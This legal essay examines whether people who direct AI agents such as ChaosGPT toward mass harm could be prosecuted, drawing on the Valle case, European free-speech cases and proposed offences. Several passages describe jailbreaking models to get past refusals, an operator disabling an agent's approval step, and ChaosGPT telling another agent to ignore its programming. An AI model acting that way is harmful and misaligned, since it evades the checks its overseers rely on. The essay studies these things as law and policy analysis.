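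Prosecutors charged Valle with conspiring to kidnap, and the Second Circuit's *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015) describes how they chose their evidence. Valle had chatted with 24 people. About ten FBI agents and prosecutors decided that 21 of them had been playing out a fantasy and three had been serious. The lead agent, Corey Walsh, testified that the serious chats contained “dates, names, and activities that you would use” in a real crime, while people in the others had used the word “fantasy”. Under cross-examination, he admitted that the fantasy chats also included dates, claims of surveillance and ovens large enough for a human being.

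Some evidence came from outside the chats. Valle had searched the internet for ways to kidnap someone and to make chloroform. He had written a document called "Abducting and Cooking Kimberly: A Blueprint" about Kimberly Sauer, a college friend in Maryland, and sent it to an Englishman he knew as Moody Blues. Two weeks later he had lunch with Sauer and told Moody Blues that she "looked absolutely mouthwatering".

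On 12 March 2013 the jury convicted Valle. The following year the trial judge, Paul Gardephe, threw out the conspiracy verdict in *United States v. Valle*. He found no real difference between the chats that prosecutors called serious and those they called fantasy. In the supposedly serious ones, Valle had agreed to kidnap three women on the same day, one in Manhattan, one in Ohio, and his wife in India or Pakistan. When the dates for kidnappings passed, nobody in the chats asked what had happened. Gardephe thought the only plausible explanation was that everyone knew no kidnapping would take place.

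Two of the three appeal judges agreed with him. They held that the prosecution had not proved a conspiracy because it had not proved that either Valle or Moody Blues really meant to kidnap anyone. Their opinion opens with a warning against punishing people for their thoughts, but they based their decision on the weakness of the prosecution's evidence, not on the First Amendment. A legislature therefore could not assume that a more carefully written offence would avoid the problem of proving intent.

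Judge Straub, who dissented, thought his colleagues had taken over the jury's job. The jurors had heard the claim that it was all a fantasy and had not believed it. Valle had told Moody Blues that kidnapping Sauer and getting away with it was an “absolute truth”, and hers was the only case with both a blueprint and a meeting. This is a serious objection, because appeal judges are supposed to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. But Moody Blues asked twice for Sauer's address, and Valle, who had asked her for it months earlier, never passed it on. He also brought his wife and daughter to the lunch with Sauer, and he bought none of the items on his list.

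### Role-play with an agent

Valle's prosecutors lost because they had admitted that conversations similar to the incriminating ones were innocent. A prosecutor with the logs of the joker, the tester and the earnest operator would have the same problem. If the tester's log is innocent, an identical log is not enough on its own to convict anyone. The Tsar Bomba in ChaosGPT's plans is much like the human-sized oven in Valle's chats, because nobody involved owned either one or had tried to get it.

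ChaosGPT's web searches would be weaker evidence of intent than Valle's were, because Valle chose his own search terms, while the agent generated the ones it used. The appeal judges accepted that a search can be evidence of intent, although an interest in a crime does not prove an intention to commit it.

Role-play with an agent differs from Valle's chats because the agent may have tools, whereas Moody Blues could only write back. If someone asks an agent to play a kidnapper and gives it a payment card, it may order chloroform. The user has then gone further than Valle, even if he still thinks of it as a game. Role-play with a text-only agent is closely comparable to Valle's chats.

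The pair who plan together can also cite the Valle ruling, but it helps them less because they know each other and work together, which makes them look far more like conspirators. Valle and his correspondents did not know one another's names, never spoke, and went weeks or months without writing.

### Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to prevent crime. Article 10 has no equivalent of *Brandenburg*'s requirement of imminent lawlessness. Judges weigh the words, the context and the penalty, so the results are harder to predict.

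Speakers can be convicted even when they say they were joking. In 2012 a Frenchman gave his three-year-old nephew a T-shirt with the words “I am a bomb” on the front, and the boy wore it to nursery school. The uncle said he had meant it to be funny, but French courts convicted him of glorifying serious crimes. In *Z.B. v. France* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, partly because a terrorist had killed children at a French school a few months before the incident.

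In January 2010, Paul Chambers, annoyed that snow had closed his local airport, joked on Twitter that he would blow it “sky high” if it did not reopen in time for his flight. English magistrates convicted him of sending a menacing message. The High Court quashed the conviction in 2012, reasoning that a message is not menacing if it would not worry the people likely to see it. By then Chambers had lost his job. ChaosGPT's tweets are more like his than like the T-shirt, since they probably frightened few of the account's followers.

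France has also limited how early criminal liability can begin. In 2014 its parliament made it an offence to prepare a terrorist act alone, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had possessed, searched for, obtained or made dangerous objects or substances, and had also done something else, which could be scouting a target, training with weapons, regularly reading websites that incite terrorism, or travelling to a war zone where terrorists operate. After a defendant, Amadou S., challenged the law, the Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2017-625 QPC of 7 April 2017* (2017) upheld most of it but struck out the words "searching for". Parliament had not defined what counted as a search, so courts could have punished acts that did not themselves show any intention to prepare a crime.

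ChaosGPT did little except search. Even before 2017, the offence also required a second kind of conduct and a terrorist purpose, and searching no longer counts as the first kind. An operator who sincerely wants mass harm but uses a text-only agent is therefore probably outside this offence. An operator whose agent orders equipment is closer to committing it, but he has not obtained anything.

The Constitutional Council attached a condition to the rest of the law. Because Parliament may not punish a criminal intention alone, the listed acts must support the claim that the defendant had one, but prosecutors also need other evidence of it, such as a letter or a witness. If courts applied this condition to agents, it would help the joker and the tester a great deal, because the agent's activity could not by itself prove what its operator wanted. The goal the operator typed is not on the list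 of acts, so a French prosecutor could offer it as the separate evidence, though its value as proof would depend on whether the operator meant it.

### Testers, novelists and satirists

The tester may have to get past a model's refusals, which could expose her to a different charge. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that wording a prompt to defeat a model's restrictions is accessing a computer without authorisation, much like tricking a database into revealing its contents. He also thinks that adding a strange string of symbols to a prompt can show that the user acted intentionally. He accepts that some of this activity is protected speech or security research, and that the law may cover only real barriers, not “speed bumps”. A refusal that disappears when the user asks again looks more like a speed bump, and a tester whose model answers without refusing has not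 bypassed anything.

Valle's second conviction, under the same computer-crime statute, was for looking up a woman he knew in a police database without a police reason. The appeal judges reversed it as well, holding that he was allowed to use the database and that a bad motive did not turn permitted access into a crime. The government had argued that concerns about ordinary computer users could wait for another case. The judges replied that they could not uphold a doubtful reading of a statute “merely because the Government promises to use it responsibly”. Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under this statute. The policy is useful to the tester, but it is the same kind of promise, and a later administration could withdraw it.

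A legislature could give testers a defence based on their purpose, as English terrorism law does for academics and journalists who hold dangerous documents. France's experience suggests that such a defence is hard to word. In 2016 its parliament made it an offence to visit terrorist websites habitually, with exceptions for good faith, journalism and research. The Constitutional Council struck the offence down in February 2017 because it restricted free communication in a way that was unnecessary, unsuitable and disproportionate, according to a commentary co-written by the law professor de Lamy. One problem was that nobody could tell how far the good-faith exception went. Parliament passed a revised version within weeks, but the Council struck that down too in December (Gogorza and de Lamy, 2018, *La seconde mort constitutionnelle du délit de consultation habituelle de sites terroristes*).

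A defence limited to recognised researchers would protect an employee of an AI company but perhaps not a teenager who tests agents at home and finds something the company missed. Adding fiction would cover a novelist who has an agent play a murderous computer for a chapter. Someone who directs an agent toward mass harm as a joke would still need the legislature to add satire. Satire has some claim to inclusion, since one LessWrong commenter credited ChaosGPT with making the danger of AI more vivid than any argument had. If the legislature instead excused everyone who has no harmful purpose, the defence would only repeat the requirement of intent. It could even leave defendants worse off if they had to prove their purpose, because prosecutors would otherwise have to prove intent.

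American courts will not necessarily strike down a law because it might apply to a novelist. In *Williams*, film companies and others worried about Hollywood films in which teenage characters have sex, and the majority dismissed such examples as “fanciful hypotheticals”. The majority thought courts could deal with a sympathetic defendant, such as someone who shows footage of atrocities, when a case arose, though by then the defendant would already have been charged.

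Some evidence suggests that people hold back when they fear official attention. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs and al-Qaeda fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, although reading them was legal. Some researchers feared that AI companies would suspend or sue them for testing models in good faith, and in March 2024 hundreds of people signed an open letter asking the companies to promise not to. But Penney measured a reaction to surveillance, and the letter was about companies, so neither shows how many testers would stop if directing an agent toward harm became a crime. The people who signed the letter also had an interest in stressing the danger.

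### Intent as a shield

People usually answer these worries by pointing out, correctly, that attempt, conspiracy and the preparation offences all require an intention that the joker, the tester and the novelist do not have. None of them should be convicted, and a carefully run trial would probably acquit most of them.

Intent is hard to judge when the conduct consists of typing, because a court has to infer it mostly from words. Valle's jurors had a legally correct definition of intent and still convicted him, though three of the four judges who reviewed the evidence thought no reasonable jury could. Gardephe worried that the jurors had acted out of “disgust and revulsion”, encouraged by prosecutors who kept reminding them that Valle was a police officer. A log full of plans to exterminate humanity could affect jurors in much the same way. Valle had spent about twenty months in custody by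 the time Gardephe threw out the verdict.

The Supreme Court took this kind of risk seriously in *Counterman*. It observed that people hold back from speaking because they fear misjudging the law, being misjudged by a court, or having to pay legal costs even if they are acquitted. An intent requirement helps with the first fear, but it helps less with the second when the evidence is a joke that reads like a plan, and it does nothing about legal costs.

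The French rule, that acts of preparation cannot prove the intention behind them, goes further. If courts elsewhere required evidence of intent from outside the prompt and the log, the joker and the tester would usually avoid conviction, and prosecutors would have good reason to look for that evidence before an arrest. However, an operator who wanted to cause the harm but never told anyone would also go free.

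## Proposed offences and how many people they would reach

Under English law, someone can often plan a massacre in detail without committing a crime if they work alone, tell nobody and have no political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, called this a "real and not theoretical gap" in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (Hall, 2025). His example was a police raid that finds careful handwritten plans for mass murder. If GPT-3.5 had written the plans as files, his example would match the case of the earnest operator with the text-only agent.

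Some of the offences that reformers have proposed would reach that operator. Others would miss him and convict the tester.

### Preparing to kill two or more people

Hall recommended that the government consider a new offence for anyone who intends to kill two or more people and engages in “any conduct in preparation” for the killings. Offenders could go to prison for life. The wording closely follows the existing offence of preparing for terrorism, but it doesn't require the offender to be acting for a cause.

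In July 2025 the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced an offence of this kind. BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier* quoted her promise to “close the gap” between terrorists and lone people obsessed with violence. The Independent reported that the police could act on preparatory steps such as research. Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 answer in which a justice minister strongly supported Hall's recommendation, though Hall had recommended only that the government consider the idea. In Australia, Queensland Parliament's *Fighting Antisemitism and Keeping Guns out of the Hands of Terrorists* (2026), the explanatory notes to a state bill, describes a similar offence of preparing or planning a crime likely to cause death.

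Hall's proposed offence would cover both earnest operators, because starting the agent is conduct in preparation and the wording does not require the preparation to be useful. It would also cover the pair, who are already guilty of conspiracy. The joker and the tester would be innocent because they do not intend to kill anyone.

Hall himself raised the main objection, which is that offences like this give the authorities a great deal of power, because police, prosecutors and juries have to work out what someone was preparing to do. They can make “terrible mistakes about a person’s true intentions”. He described the existing offence's requirement to prove terrorism as “some sort of safeguard” against convicting too many people. His version replaces it with a minimum of two intended victims, which is a weaker safeguard because the number of victims is part of the plan itself. Even someone who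 types “destroy humanity” as a joke has specified more than two. A cause usually leaves evidence outside the plan, such as a manifesto or membership of a group.

A more cautious government bill of February 2025 proposed up to four years in prison for possessing an offensive weapon with violent intent, even at home. The offence requires a physical object, so it would not cover any of the five operators. Even the one whose agent orders equipment would not have such an object, because his orders fail.

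### Getting past safeguards

Krook considers five situations in which an AI agent helps to commit a crime. For each, he asks whether existing law reaches the user, the agent, the developer and any human the agent hires. Of the twenty answers, one is a clear yes, for the user who intends the agent to commit the crime, ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no.

The tally overstates the gap in the law, because at least five of the nine are the AI agents themselves, and Krook rejects prosecuting those. The clear yes is also less helpful than it looks, because the user in Krook's example goes on to rob a bank successfully, and none of the twenty is a lone operator whose agent fails.

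Krook proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, but doesn't draft its wording. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that it would burden people who bypass safeguards for research. Judged by the five cases, that burden would be heavy. The tester wants to know whether the model refuses and what it does if pressed, so getting around refusals is close to being her job. The offence would miss an earnest operator who picks a model without safeguards, because there would be nothing to bypass. In the ChaosGPT video, the operator switched off the approval step, but Auto-GPT offered that setting to everyone. Only the program really tried to defeat a safeguard, when it told the second agent to ignore its programming.

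Parliament could protect the tester by also requiring an intention to cause serious harm. The bypass would then matter mainly as evidence of that intention, and it would be hard to explain why an operator with the same intention should escape liability because their model complied without one.

Krook also suggests strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. One of his models is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. That rule would suit an operator whose agent gets out of control and hurts somebody, but none of the five agents hurts anybody.

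In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) reviewed how terrorists might use AI. Of the seven kinds of harm from generative AI he considered, he found chatbots that radicalise their users the hardest to deal with. His suggested offence, as quoted by Computer Weekly, covers making a program “specifically designed to stir up hatred” on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He preferred this to an offence about terrorist chatbots because he foresaw “immense difficulties” in proving that someone had designed a chatbot to produce terrorist content.

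The John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* reports that the ban would also cover possessing such a program, so it could reach users. It would not reach ChaosGPT's operator, because ChaosGPT targeted everyone rather than people of a particular race, religion or sexuality. If he had set the program to post messages against one ethnic group, he might have been guilty even if he was joking. Hall noted that some terrorist chatbots are already presented as fun or satire.

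### Endangering humanity

The most ambitious proposal is an international crime called *postericide*. According to *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017), a person would commit it by “intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity”. McKinnon, a political theorist, considers humanity near extinction when a process is under way that would kill everyone if it continued. The crime consists of conduct of a type fit to start such a process or make one worse. Her examples are a president who wrecks the Paris climate agreement, and a company that cools the planet with reflective particles and then goes bankrupt, causing temperatures to shoot up.

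She compares the crime to drunk driving. A prosecutor has to show only that the driver had more alcohol in his blood than the law allows, not that this particular driver was likely to hit somebody. For AI agents, as under Austria's rule on impossible attempts, the result would depend on how broadly a court described the type of conduct. Legislators can use road death figures to set an alcohol limit, but they have no comparable figures for agents ordered to destroy humanity.

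McKinnon thinks that probably only groups such as states or multinational companies could act on the necessary scale, although courts would try the individuals responsible. Postericide therefore fits a company that builds a dangerous system much better than an individual with a laptop, and it would cover none of the five operators. Because recklessness is enough, it could one day cover someone who ran an actually dangerous agent as a joke for a video.

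Another proposed international crime is *omnicide*, the intentional destruction of humanity. The argument for it is that new technologies could allow many states and private groups to cause extinction on their own, and that neither genocide nor crimes against humanity properly describes such an act.

A completed omnicide would leave nobody to prosecute it, so the offence's reach would depend on the rule for attempts. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires a substantial step that begins the crime, and it covers attempts that fail because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions, such as the weakness of an agent. A court would still have to decide whether typing a goal is a substantial step, as an American court would on a charge of attempted murder. The main objection to using an omnicide offence against operators is that it would change the name of the charge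 without making it easier to prove.

### Punishing the request itself

England and Wales have an offence that seems to punish people simply for what they ask for. Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to intentionally request an intimate deepfake of an adult who does not consent, unless the requester reasonably believes the adult consents. The offence applies “regardless of whether the purported intimate image is created”. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, or 51 weeks once another sentencing provision takes effect. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says that the government acted after a controversy over sexualised images from X's AI tool, Grok. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026 under the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026).

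An equivalent offence for AI agents would make it a crime to ask an agent to kill people, whatever the agent then did. Courts would not need to decide whether the agent could have carried out the killings or whether the request went beyond preparation and became an attempt.

However, the deepfake offence may not cover requests made only to a machine. Section 66F(4) defines a request as one directed to a particular person or persons, or one made available to people. A private prompt to an image generator may therefore not count, just as an order to GPT-3.5 is not solicitation, because the recipient is not a person. A prosecutor could answer that the company running the generator is a legal person, or that anyone can read a request posted publicly to Grok. If those arguments failed, the prosecutor would have to use the separate offence of *creating* a deepfake, which requires an image. So the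 guilt of someone who asks only a machine may well depend on what the machine produces.

If Parliament drafted the AI version to cover machines clearly, the offence would apply to all five operators, because the joker and the tester make their requests as deliberately as the others. This may be acceptable for deepfakes, since asking for a sexual picture of a colleague wrongs her even if the person asking thinks it is funny, but a joke about destroying humanity does not wrong anyone in that way.

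The Act offers a defence of reasonable excuse, but the defendant has to prove it. The tester could probably do so from her records, while the joker would have to persuade magistrates that a funny video was a reasonable excuse. Within two years, the government must review how the defence is working.

The table assumes that every agent is still incapable.

| Proposed offence | Joker | Tester | Earnest, text-only agent | Earnest, agent acts in the world | Pair |
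|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to kill two or more people (Hall) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possessing a weapon with violent intent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Knowingly bypassing safeguards (Krook) | Only if he bypasses one | Probably | Only if he bypasses one | Only if he bypasses one | Only if they bypass one |
| Making or possessing a program designed to stir up hatred (Hall) | No | No | No | No | No |
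| Postericide (McKinnon) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Attempted omnicide | No | No | Doubtful | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Asking a machine to kill | Yes, unless he proves an excuse | Probably not, if she proves an excuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The case against new crimes

Douglas Husak, an American philosopher of law, argued in his 2008 book *Overcriminalization* that legislatures create far too many crimes and should have to justify each one. He would criminalize creating a risk of harm only if the risk is substantial, the law would reduce it, and the offender is culpable with respect to the harm itself. Operators who earnestly seek mass harm meet the culpability condition, but a text-only agent running on GPT-3.5 poses no substantial risk to anyone, and the evidence that punishment would deter its operator is weak.

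A supporter of Hall's offence could reply that the risk comes from the man, who may look for a better weapon. That is a good reason to monitor him, but whether it justifies convicting him depends partly on how often such people go on to hurt somebody, which nobody knows.

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner also worry about remoteness from harm. The earlier the law steps in, the more decisions a person still has to make before anybody gets hurt, and convicting him at that stage denies him the chance to change his mind. This argument is strong for a man who knows that he would have to carry out the plans himself. It is weaker for an operator who thinks he has already done his last act, because the remaining steps fall to software, which will not stop for reasons of conscience.

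Husak also objects to overlapping offences, because a prosecutor can charge them all and offer to drop some in return for a guilty plea. The pair already face life imprisonment for conspiracy, so Hall's offence would mostly give prosecutors another charge to bargain with. Existing offences also cover many people who plan alone. In 2020, for example, an English court jailed Anwar Driouich, who had written in a Facebook chat that he wanted to carry out a massacre. The charges concerned 10 kg of ammonium nitrate and seven terrorist manuals. Hall accepts that a lone planner has to be particularly careful not to commit some other serious offence. A new crime would therefore matter mostly for people who have no partner, cause, weapon or illegal document.

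A very broad offence also leaves police and prosecutors to decide who is really a criminal. If asking a machine to kill were a crime, they would presumably ignore most people who were joking. The Law Commission once counted on the same restraint, but Mrs Ryan, the buyer of the cheap video recorder, was still prosecuted. Hall says that the authorities have used their discretion well in terrorism cases, but he credits this to a mature system with a familiar threshold, which a new offence would not have.

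### Ten thousand prompts

How much harm bad decisions could do depends on how many innocent people look guilty. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people type "destroy humanity" or something similar into an AI agent, and 100 of them mean it. An offence of asking a machine to kill would reach all 10,000. One that requires intent would in principle reach only the 100, but someone would have to identify them among the 10,000.

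Suppose next that a company has a test that flags 90% of the users who are serious and 5% of those who are not. It would flag 90 of the 100 serious users, missing ten, and 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of the 585 people flagged would be serious, because harmless users outnumber serious ones 99 to 1.

The rarer serious users are, the smaller their share of the suspects. If only ten people were serious, the test would catch nine of them along with about 500 others, so fewer than one suspect in fifty would be serious. With the original 100 serious users, the test could wrongly flag no more than four of the 9,900 harmless users if 19 out of every 20 suspects were to be serious.

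A second check with the same accuracy would narrow the 585 suspects to 81 serious users and about 25 others, so roughly three in four of those left would be serious. But this works only if the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. It probably would if both relied on the same log, because a prompt that misled one reviewer is likely to mislead the next. Reviewers would do better to look for other evidence, such as a purchase or a diary. Each check also misses some serious users, and the two together would miss 19 of the 100.

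Britain's Prevent programme, which takes referrals of people who may be at risk of becoming terrorists, has real figures for a related problem. According to official statistics that Hall cites, it received 6,921 referrals in the year to March 2024, of which 162 were about possible school massacres. Its panels discussed 31 of those cases and adopted 19, or about 12% of the 162. This is close to the 15% in the example, but the panels were choosing people to support, and the share who would have attacked a school was presumably much lower.

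A trial would be more careful than any of these tests, and many of the 495 would never be tried. But an arrest can do a lot of harm to someone who is later acquitted, as it did to Valle, who spent twenty months in custody.

### Warnings, bans and visits

A 15% chance that somebody is serious is far too low for a conviction but high enough to justify a phone call. A response can rest on weaker evidence if it places less of a burden on people who were joking.

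Before the agent starts, a company could warn all 10,000 users that it keeps records and may contact the police. This would cost almost nothing, and nobody would have to decide which users were serious. Some people would carry on anyway, as ChaosGPT's operator did when he saw the warning about continuous mode. A warning would also encourage the most determined users to switch to a model on their own computers.

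Banning the 585 suspects would take the agent away from 90 people who wanted to kill with it. Most of the others would only be inconvenienced, but a tester could lose access to the model she was studying, so the company would need to offer a quick appeal. Bans are easy to evade. Krook, arguing against punishing AI agents themselves, points out that a user could open another account, and a banned user can do the same. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shootings.

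Visitors can notice things that are not in a log, such as a crossbow in the bedroom or signs that a user has stopped eating. At Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, police already work with other professionals on people who are dangerously fixated on celebrities, and its detectives can make arrests if a case turns out to be urgent. If each visit took two people half a day, visiting all 585 suspects would take 585 working days of staff time, or six and a half for every serious user on the list. That is expensive, but most of the users who were joking would only lose an hour and feel some embarrassment.

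Hall warns against expecting too much from support services. He asks how long the waiting lists are, and how therapy can compete with hours spent on an absorbing and violent website. Two of his cases suggest his concern is justified. Danyal Hussein's school referred him to Prevent, which worked with him until 2018, and in 2020 he murdered two sisters in a London park. Jake Davison's mother contacted Prevent about him in 2016. The police later took away his shotgun after he hit two teenagers, but returned it in July 2021, and within weeks he shot five people dead. Keeping the gun would also have been a non-criminal response, and probably a more useful one than counselling.

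Courts can also restrict people through civil orders. Hall describes how the police obtained a five-year Serious Crime Prevention Order against Ahmed Aweys, an Islamist extremist with several convictions. A similar order could forbid an operator from running AI agents or require him to declare his devices. To get one without a conviction, the police would have to show that he had been involved in serious crime, which is doubtful for a man with a folder of plans. Breaching an order can lead to prison, and Aweys had already served time for breaching two earlier ones. Because judges make these orders on the civil standard of proof, some of the 495 could be restricted on evidence too weak to convict them.
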